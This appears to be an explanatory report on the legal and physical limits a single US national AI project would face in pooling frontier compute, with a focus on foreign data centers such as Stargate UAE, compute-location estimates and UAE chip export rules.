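# Compute abroad and foreign investment as limits on a single US national AI project

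## What would a single national AI project have to bring together?

A national AI project would be a US government-directed programme to pool the computing capacity of the leading American AI companies, or "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No such programme exists. Since 2024 several writers and one official commission have forecast or recommended one, usually by analogy with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. But the Manhattan Project built its own plants on American land, whereas a national AI project would start with machines that private companies already own, rent and run. Some of those machines are in other countries, and foreign investors, including state funds, own parts of the labs.

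A single national AI project would have to bring together frontier compute, which is the AI chips, and the data centers holding them, that companies use to develop and run the most capable models. Chip performance differs between generations, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. If a newer chip has 2.5 times the performance of an H100, a data center with 100,000 of the newer chips counts as 250,000 H100e.

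### The proposals

The best-known forecast came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across all cognitive work. His main reasons were that no startup can keep such a system safe from Chinese espionage and that no chief executive should command it alone. In his account, the leading labs merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He thought this could happen without nationalization, through something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the cloud companies, the labs and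 the government.

Aschenbrenner wanted the project to use "every GPU we can find" (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work), which implies using machines in other countries, but he also wanted it to ensure that the next trillions of dollars of data centers are built in the United States. He hoped to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies through a pact like the one in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work, so some foreign capacity might come through agreements between governments. Companies, however, were already building elsewhere. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, contrasted his hopes with the data centers that American firms were planning in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where electricity was plentiful and regulation light.

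Within months, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted to approve, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its ten key recommendations. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority, with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", and for a "DX Rating" on items in the AI supply chain. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating, the Pentagon's highest, before their other orders. Despite the program's name, neither measure transfers a company or a building to the state. It is sensible to include cloud and data center companies along with the labs, since labs often rent the machines they use.

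Researchers have since worked on what such a project would involve, mostly without endorsing it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a US national project as one of four possible futures and judge it too dangerous, preferring an international halt. They say the government could nationalize the developers, build a project of its own, or form a public-private partnership. They leave open how the project would absorb other developers, American and foreign. For domestic firms, they point to Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on priority orders. For other countries, they suggest only inducements and threats, such as access to AI capabilities or sanctions. They also note that the project could fail if progress "requires more compute than the US owns".

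Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that centralization has already happened and asks how to make it safer. She writes in a footnote that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts and lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The government might in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project, without nationalizing any companies, by taking up enough of the available computing power. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and concedes that setting up and securing a national project "wouldn't be easy".

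### What officials said in 2026

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. One clause would have the programme develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

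In 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI might be better as a government project, though according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* he thought this unlikely "on the current trajectory".

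By June, discussion had turned to government stakes in AI companies. President Trump told reporters that the public could have a "partnership in this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. His advisers disagreed about how to structure the stakes and had not reached a decision. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the equity to seed savings accounts for Americans, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Thubron (2026) wrote in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that the talks reportedly centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

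Others in the administration opposed the idea. Asked on television in September whether the government should take ownership stakes in AI companies, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered "I hope not" (BOL News, *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). Two weeks later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the Vice President praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump, however, told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

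On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated task is to coordinate the federal government's own efforts to keep America ahead, which falls short of a single national project. When company representatives later met officials, they discussed how the companies would police themselves, with internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year and a first meeting of an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

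These statements cover threats, equity and voluntary oversight, but none is a plan to combine the labs' compute, and a shareholding alone would not do it. Officials have in mind a stake like the government's holding of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Thubron notes that Washington converted $11.1 billion of subsidy into those shares and took no board seats. A passive shareholder of that sort collects returns but does not direct how the company uses its computers.

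### Three ways to consolidate

Consolidation means bringing separately owned labs and compute under one direction. The government could do this through ownership, orders or contracts, and each would require something different from the people who control the compute.

Taking ownership means acquiring a company or its assets, either from a willing seller or by force of law. The government gets only what the previous owner had. If it buys a lab that rents its chips, it gets the rental agreement, some model files and the staff's employment contracts, but the chips still belong to someone else. Some arrangements fall short of full ownership. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that gives it a say in certain company decisions, although the Japanese firm Nippon Steel owns the company. The American government can evidently have some control over a foreign-owned firm,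 at least when the plants are in America.

An order does not transfer ownership. The state tells a company to make its capacity available to the project, ahead of or instead of other customers. The recipient must be subject to American law and able to carry out the order, which in practice means the operator, the company that runs the data center or sells cloud service from it. The operator's engineers hold the administrator credentials and decide which jobs run on which chips, so an order to a shareholder or a property company would accomplish far less.

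Pooling by contract needs the consent of several parties. The operator must agree to sell the capacity, and the lab that already rents it must agree to give it up or to work inside the project. Lenders with a claim on the chips may also have a say. But a contract works in any country whose government does not object, and it requires no legal power over foreigners. Aschenbrenner and the Commission mainly had this route in mind.

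In practice the three would mix. A company that knows an order is coming will readily sign a contract, which is presumably why Aschenbrenner put "voluntarily" in quotation marks.

### The layers of one data center

The common labels "American" and "foreign" are misleading because a data center can have ties to more than one country. Suppose a San Francisco lab trains its models in a data center in Finland.

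| Layer | In the invented example | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and host state | Finland | Apply its own law, send in police, restrict power or permits |
| Building owner | A Canadian pension fund's property company | Control entry to the building, enforce the lease |
| Chip owner | A Luxembourg finance company with Japanese lenders | Repossess or sell the chips after a default |
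| Operator | A Texas cloud company | Assign machines to jobs, grant access or cut it off |
| Tenant | The San Francisco lab | Choose what runs on its share of the machines |
| The lab's shareholders | American founders and funds, and an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with 6% | Vote, sell, or sue over the price of a takeover |

Suppose the US government wants this hall for its project. If it buys the lab, the Abu Dhabi fund may dispute the price, and the government becomes a tenant in Finland. If it sends an order to the Texas company, engineers in Texas could probably transfer the machines to a new user remotely. But they could keep the machines running only as long as the technicians in Finland come to work and the Finnish authorities leave the power on. If Finland forbids the transfer, the company has to break either US or Finnish law. A contract avoids that conflict if Finland doesn't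 object, but the lab has to give up its share of the hall.

Refusing service is much easier than securing it. An operator on another continent can lock out a user, but a training run that lasts months requires whoever controls each layer in the table to cooperate, or at least not interfere. American control over a foreign site may therefore be enough to deny the site to a rival but too weak for the project to depend on.

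If the hall were in Ohio instead, American officers could enter it with a court order and foreign police could not, even if the Abu Dhabi fund also bought the building. Foreign ownership would have increased, but the fund would be left with only its votes, its contracts and a claim for compensation. Where a data center stands, who runs it and who owns the company that uses it are separate questions, and you can infer little about one from the answer to another.

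### Jurisdiction, and three classes of capacity

International law distinguishes between two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, which can extend to its own companies and citizens abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to carry out those rules by force, and it normally stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

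In the invented case, Congress could require the Texas company to obey an order about its Finnish machines, but American marshals could not seize them in Finland without Finland's consent. The government could instead fine the company, seize its property in Texas and prosecute its executives at home. That pressure may work as well as physical control on a firm with most of its business in the United States, but it may have very little effect on a Finnish operator with nothing in America.

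This is why the operator makes a better dividing line than the owner of the building or the chips. All capacity falls into one of three classes:

- On US soil: the United States can both make rules and enforce them directly, whoever holds the shares.
- Abroad and US-operated: it can make rules for the operator and enforce them through the operator's people and property at home, while the host state (the country where the data center stands) keeps physical control.
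- Abroad and not US-operated: it has to rely on the host state, on contracts held by American tenants, or on indirect leverage such as the export conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, attaches to advanced chips.

Some foreign sites are hard to classify. An American cloud company may run a site through a subsidiary incorporated under the host state's law, or share the work with a local partner. The classification depends on who can actually log in and reassign the machines.

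The classes also leave out the lab's shareholders, because shares do not move with the chips. A different body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), reviews foreign investment in American companies for national security risk.

Some argue that full consolidation is impossible because a US project couldn't take control of compute abroad or override foreign investors in the United States. Others argue that most of the compute is already in the United States, that foreign investors there can be outvoted or bought out, and that the project could do without the compute abroad.

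## Where is the computing capacity of American AI companies?

No public register lists AI chips by country, so every figure for where the capacity is located is an estimate. The most thorough estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group. Its latest, published in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, is that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and roughly 18% in the rest of the world. Only some of that 18% serves American companies, because it also includes the machines of European and Asian firms and capacity that Chinese firms rent outside China.

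### Counting chips by country

Epoch derived the 72% mainly from customs records. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, so nearly all of them cross a border on the way to a data center, and customs officers log what they are and where they came from. Epoch adds the chips that countries make for their own use and converts the total into computing power. China received about 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relayed Epoch's findings.

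The newsletter also reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These numbers are second-hand, but they are consistent with the overall 72%, because companies bought far more compute in the last two years than in the three before. If they are right, the American share rose while companies were announcing their largest projects abroad.

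Customs data can mislead, though. Tariff codes are too coarse to single out AI chips, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), for example, uses the code for all processor and controller circuits as a stand-in. Servers also pass through other countries on the way to their destination. S&P Global (2026) found that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, mostly because of computer servers, but Mexico's own server exports were rising too. Counting all the imported servers as capacity in Mexico would therefore greatly overstate how much is there. Smugglers also misreport shipments. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025.

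Epoch AI's older estimate came from a list of known GPU clusters, which it compiled from company announcements and press reports. By that count, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan, France and Britain played marginal roles. The list includes only disclosed clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's machines. Still, customs forms and press reports are very different kinds of evidence, and the estimates based on each put the American share near three-quarters. The estimates for China differ more, partly because they cover different periods.

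A newer database, from Epoch AI, relies on satellite photographs. Epoch's analysts find a site through news or permits and count the cooling units outside the buildings. They multiply this count by each unit's capacity, then divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment, to estimate the power the computers can draw. They infer the computing capacity from that figure and what they know of the owner's chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that four out of five power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It puts the database's coverage at 45% of the world's AI compute in November 2026, with a range from 30% to 78%.

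Nobody should compute national shares from this database, because the analysts deliberately admit smaller sites abroad than at home. It is more useful for finding the giants. Epoch AI lists 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computers, and the five largest are all American:

- Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX (1,246 MW)
- Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic (1,037 MW)
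- Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle provides to OpenAI (824 MW)
- Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW)
- Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636 MW)

### Owning and renting

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also uses manufacturers' financial reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. Together, these companies' chips account for the large majority of the world's computing capacity. Sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million H100e were working by then if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. The sales figures do not show where buyers installed the chips.

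Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides AI chips among their owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI later calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers" with the largest fleets of data centers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

This 71% measures who owns the chips, whereas the 72% from customs records measures where they are. A Google chip in Finland counts only towards the 71%, and a chip in Texas that belongs to a small cloud company counts only towards the 72%. Chinese customers owned just over 5% by the ownership estimate, while China's share was about 10% by the location estimate. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could account for much of the difference.

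The labs own little computing capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how much they use, but describes its estimates as more tentative than the group's usual work. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100e by assuming a likely mix of Nvidia chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible rental prices gave a broadly similar answer.

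On this estimate, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100e. xAI, which mostly uses its own buildings in Memphis, had 600,000 to 700,000 H100e. Together, the three companies used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute. With the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. Cloud customers, advertising systems, smaller developers and others used the rest.

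The labs rent their computing capacity, and the contracts that determine its location are often secret, so outsiders can locate only some of it. Anthropic had around 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle at the end of 2025, which may have been close to half of its total. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e was abroad. OpenAI's total also omits the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, perhaps another 25%. OpenAI receives a share of the revenue from these chips but does not control them. Cloud companies run such services from data centers in many countries, so the labs' own figures omit some of the foreign capacity that serves American models.

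### The main sites abroad

The table lists the largest projects outside the US and China in Epoch's data, plus Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf. The Saudi, Indian, South Korean and French rows describe plans as they stood in 2025. A dash marks missing data.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Tenant | Planned MW | Working MW | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely, for the chips) | G42 with US partners | OpenAI | 1,000 | 0 (Nov 2026) | Under construction; first 200 MW due Dec 2026 |
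| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | – | G42 with US partners | G42 and US companies | 4,000 | 0 (Oct 2026) | Announced; redesign under way |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | – | – | 500 | 0 (2025) | Announced; due about 2030 |
| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | DataVolt | – | – | 1,500 | 0 (2025) | Announced; first 300 MW due 2028 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | Reliance Industries | – | Reliance Jio, cloud customers | 1,000 | 0 (2025) | Announced; due 2027 |
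| South-west South Korea | – | – | – | 3,000 | 0 (2025) | Announced; due 2028 |
| Fluidstack campus, France | – | Fluidstack (builder) | Mistral | 1,000 | 0 (2025) | Announced; due 2028 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | – | DayOne | – | – | 473 (2026) | Running |
| Amazon cloud sites, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers | – | – | Running; service still disrupted in Sept 2026 |

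Only the Stargate UAE row names an American lab as the tenant. The French campus is for Mistral, a French developer, and Reliance plans to use much of its own capacity. The plans add up to 12 GW, compared with the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI has found at its 99 sites, but most of the 12 GW had only been announced when Epoch recorded it. The Malaysian site is real and large, and an earlier edition of Epoch's list ranked it among the most powerful in the world. OpenAI announced smaller projects in Norway and Britain later in 2025, but even if both had gone ahead in full, they would not have changed the overall situation much.

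Stargate UAE is the largest foreign site with a known American lab behind it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, still shows no working capacity. It projects 200 MW and 253,000 H100e for December 2026, then 1,000 MW and about 2.02 million H100e for January 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. These dates are uncertain. The latest satellite image is a year old and showed two partly complete buildings, with no clear sign of others. Epoch set the December date by comparing the site with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that is itself more than a year late.

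People close to the project are more confident. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* cites an executive of a state AI company who claims that work never stopped and that the first 200 MW are almost finished. But The National's commentary *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. It is reasonable to expect the first 200 MW around the turn of the year, but the full gigawatt in early 2028 is much less certain. Reported export agreements let G42, Oracle or both acquire about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that would fill only about the first 200 MW. Filling the rest would require a larger allowance or far more powerful chips.

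Even at full size, Stargate UAE would be a modest part of OpenAI's capacity. Its projected 2.02 million H100e exceeds OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, but the company expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 8% of the total. The first 200 MW would be around 4% of the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have at the end of 2026.

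The remaining 4 GW of the campus may not be built in one place. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates were quietly revising the plan because of the war with Iran. The original design was a single site of about 26 square kilometres. Officials now favour several smaller sites, with some facilities underground and air defences against drones and missiles. G42 says that construction is on schedule and that it keeps the details under review.

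### Serving users or training models

AI companies use compute mainly for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. A large training run splits one calculation across tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so it works best when the chips are close together. Inference is easier to divide because a small group of chips can handle each request without waiting for the others. A company can therefore spread its inference across the world with little loss of performance.

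Statements by the backers of the Abu Dhabi campus suggest it is meant for inference. They claim it could offer low-latency service to nearly half the world's people, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished project could connect every government body and business in the Emirates to the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services to other countries. None of these backers describes the site as a place to develop OpenAI's next model.

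The hardware at the Abu Dhabi campus would, however, allow training. The first 200 MW would hold 253,000 H100e, somewhat fewer than the roughly 300,000 at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI built for training and now rents to Anthropic. A lab could use it for a substantial training job or for many of the smaller experiments that make up AI research. Splitting the rest of the campus into scattered sites would make it less suitable for the largest runs. Even if labs used the campus only for inference, it would help training in the United States, because serving users from Abu Dhabi frees capacity in Texas.

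### Why companies build abroad

The main attraction of the Emirates is quick access to electricity. In the United States, about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection, and a new AI campus can wait years, as a commentary in The National notes. In the Emirates, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a solar and battery project to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centers.

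The Emirates do not currently have this much spare power. The country used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, including 3 TWh for data centers, and the full 5 GW campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. American companies have also found ways around the queue for grid connections at home. If the newsletter's figure of 78% for early 2026 is correct, these delays have not yet pushed most new capacity abroad.

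Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, as Epoch thinks likely, OpenAI can use them without financing them. This helps OpenAI considerably, because its computing needs roughly quadruple every year.

Latency, the delay before a reply arrives, is a weaker reason to run models near their users than the advertising suggests. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back through optical fibre. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice this delay, though it is more annoying in a spoken conversation. Local data rules are harder to get around. Since 2018, for example, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their payment data in India. A bank or ministry under a strict rule like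 this may be unable to send its records to a model that runs only in Texas.

Companies now have to weigh these advantages against the risk of attack. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the Emirates, and an attack damaged another in Bahrain. The same month Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that sites in the region linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, and in April the Iranian military mentioned Stargate in a video. Spreading data centers across more sites offers some protection, but every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, which reduces the speed and cost advantages that drew the companies to the Gulf.

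## Who controls the data centers being built in the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

No single party controls Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that will serve OpenAI. The Emirati state and companies close to it hold the land, the electricity, the buildings and probably the chips. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the machines, and the US government decides who may buy more chips. Less of Saudi Arabia's main project exists so far. Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has an American licence to buy a limited number of chips.

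### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times. Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala also own parts of it. G42 is legally a company, but it seems unlikely to resist an instruction from the Emirati government when Sheikh Tahnoun has so much say in both.

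| Layer | Who holds it | What that party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and host state | The UAE | Apply its own law, enter the site, stop deliveries |
| Electricity | State-backed utilities | Reduce or cut the supply |
| Buildings and cooling | Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary | Close the doors, turn off the cooling |
| Chips | G42, probably; Nvidia supplies them | Move or sell them, within US export rules |
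| Computers | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Assign machines to jobs, grant access or cut it off |
| Capacity | OpenAI, as tenant | Choose what runs on its share |

The partners in Stargate UAE announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, which would make it a US-operated project abroad. But operating a data center involves two jobs. Khazna provides the building, power connections and cooling, which the industry calls colocation, while a cloud company administers the computers. G42 has its own cloud company, Core42, which already runs GPUs in other countries, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. If Core42 administered some of the machines in Abu Dhabi, a US order to Oracle would not cover them, even if they were in the same hall as Oracle's.

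The owner of the chips is uncertain. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, lists the partners and the planned capacity but not the buyer of the hardware. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reported that the first phase would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, which matches G42's reported yearly share of the chips that Washington agreed in outline to let into the country. The match is only suggestive evidence that G42 is the owner, since American companies have a much larger share and could supply the site from it.

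For a national project, the contract would matter more than who owns the chips. The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know how long OpenAI's rights last, whether G42 can take machines back, or whether OpenAI may transfer its capacity to someone else. If OpenAI lacks that last right, the US government would need G42's consent to use the capacity. Some of it may already be meant for Emirati users. OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and that the partnership would bring its tools into Emirati government, energy, health care and schools. If a national project took the whole site for American research, OpenAI would have to serve those users from somewhere else or fail to deliver what it announced.

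The state's control is strongest over electricity. The National reports that the UAE does not yet permit corporate power purchase agreements, in which a large customer buys electricity directly from a particular generator. Some American developers avoid relying on the grid by building power plants beside their data centers, but OpenAI and Oracle have no obvious way to do the same in Abu Dhabi without the state's cooperation. Backup generators would keep the machines running for a while, but they depend on fuel deliveries.

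From the United States, OpenAI and Oracle could presumably lock G42 out of their software and erase the models, leaving the Emirates with expensive hardware that local engineers would have to set up again. The Emirati government could stop the whole site and would keep the hardware.

A host government may not need to take drastic action to exert pressure. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how the host gradually gains leverage in other disputes once American companies depend on a site that would be costly to replace. The host may also have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings adds that the risk depends on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what work it does there, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States.

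A host state can agree to give up some of these powers. Estonia keeps copies of its main government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to an article on "digital embassies" by the business news service EnterpriseAM. The United States could in principle ask the Emirates for something similar, though OpenAI's announcement mentions no such immunity for Stargate UAE. It would be a large request, because Abu Dhabi would be giving up access to the centerpiece of its economic plans rather than to some storage, as Luxembourg did.

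### Has the first phase opened?

Epoch AI still listed the first 200 MW as not operating in mid-November 2026, though people involved in the project had been predicting its opening all year. In February the contractor ALEC, which is owned by the Dubai government's investment company, told the stock exchange that the structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In a May speech reported in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon". A month later Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, gave the third quarter as the expected date.

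The third quarter has ended, and the most specific account of the work is from August. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, as saying that within about a year of the announcement workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings, put equipment on the roofs and started installation inside. He said Khazna would hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year. He also said that hundreds of pieces of equipment were already stored on the site, so the war had not delayed the work.

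There is no strong reason to doubt what Jasmin and the ambassador say about buildings and deliveries. Both have reasons to say that work is on schedule, but such claims are easy to disprove. Neither claim shows that a data center is working. Even after a handover from Khazna, the customer still has to install and test its computers, unless it has already done so.

### How Washington came to permit the chips

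The United States has the most legal control over these data centers when chips are exported to them. A company needs authorization from BIS to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf, and the UAE spent more than a year getting lasting authorization.

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep 20% and American companies would take the rest, according to SemiAnalysis. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the quota would add 1.25 million H100e a year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, The Straits Times reports. Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, calls the chip agreement preliminary and says it could be extended to 2030.

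The framework did not itself authorize any shipment. Five months later, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) noted that the export rules were still undefined, although G42 was by then in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chipmakers about joining the campus.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company's limit is about 87,500 H100e, roughly a third of what Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to hold. The chips that reached the Emirates by May 2026 presumably came in under this approval or under licences for American companies. G42 needed many more chips than this approval allowed, and it got a different kind of permission for them.

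### The rule of July 2026

For US export controls, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that determine which goods exporters can send there without applying for a licence each time. On 10 July 2026, a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took effect. It moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into A:5. European allies, Japan and South Korea get similar treatment.

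AI chips got special handling. In principle, exporters need a licence to send the most advanced ones anywhere in the world. In practice BIS enforces this only for some country groups, D:4 among them, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Once the UAE left D:4, therefore, anyone there could have bought the chips freely. BIS prevented this by keeping the licence requirement for the UAE specifically and then exempting a list of approved recipients:

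- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, though not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 (with its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and the subsidiaries of all eight, with no end date

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A company that isn't on the list can ask to be added. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, then has 30 days to decide. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to be added or get an ordinary licence before installing its own chips in the UAE.

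MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund that holds shares in several American labs, is not on the list, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX still needs the licences, and a stated intention binds BIS much less than a place on the list would.

The rule contains no annual quota. Officials may still use the May 2025 framework's figure of 500,000 chips as a guide to what they allow, but nothing in the July text would stop a company such as Microsoft from shipping more. Other controls still apply, including those on particular uses and on blacklisted users.

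Moving AI chips from one user to another inside the UAE normally requires an American licence, but the exemption for government agencies covers the Emirati Ministry of Defense. If the Emirati government took the machines at Stargate UAE during a dispute with Washington and gave them to the ministry, the transfer would apparently need no licence under the wording of the rule, as long as no separate ban on the use or the user applied. The US government would have to amend the rule before it could call the transfer an export violation. It could do so quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual notice and public comment, but the Emirates would already have the machines.

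The next administration can also withdraw the chip approvals quickly, because they were granted by rule. Before the November midterms, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate the approvals if they won Congress. They had asked whether the approvals were influenced by a $500 million deal in which an Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that a full reversal was hard to imagine, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

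### Microsoft's earlier deal with G42
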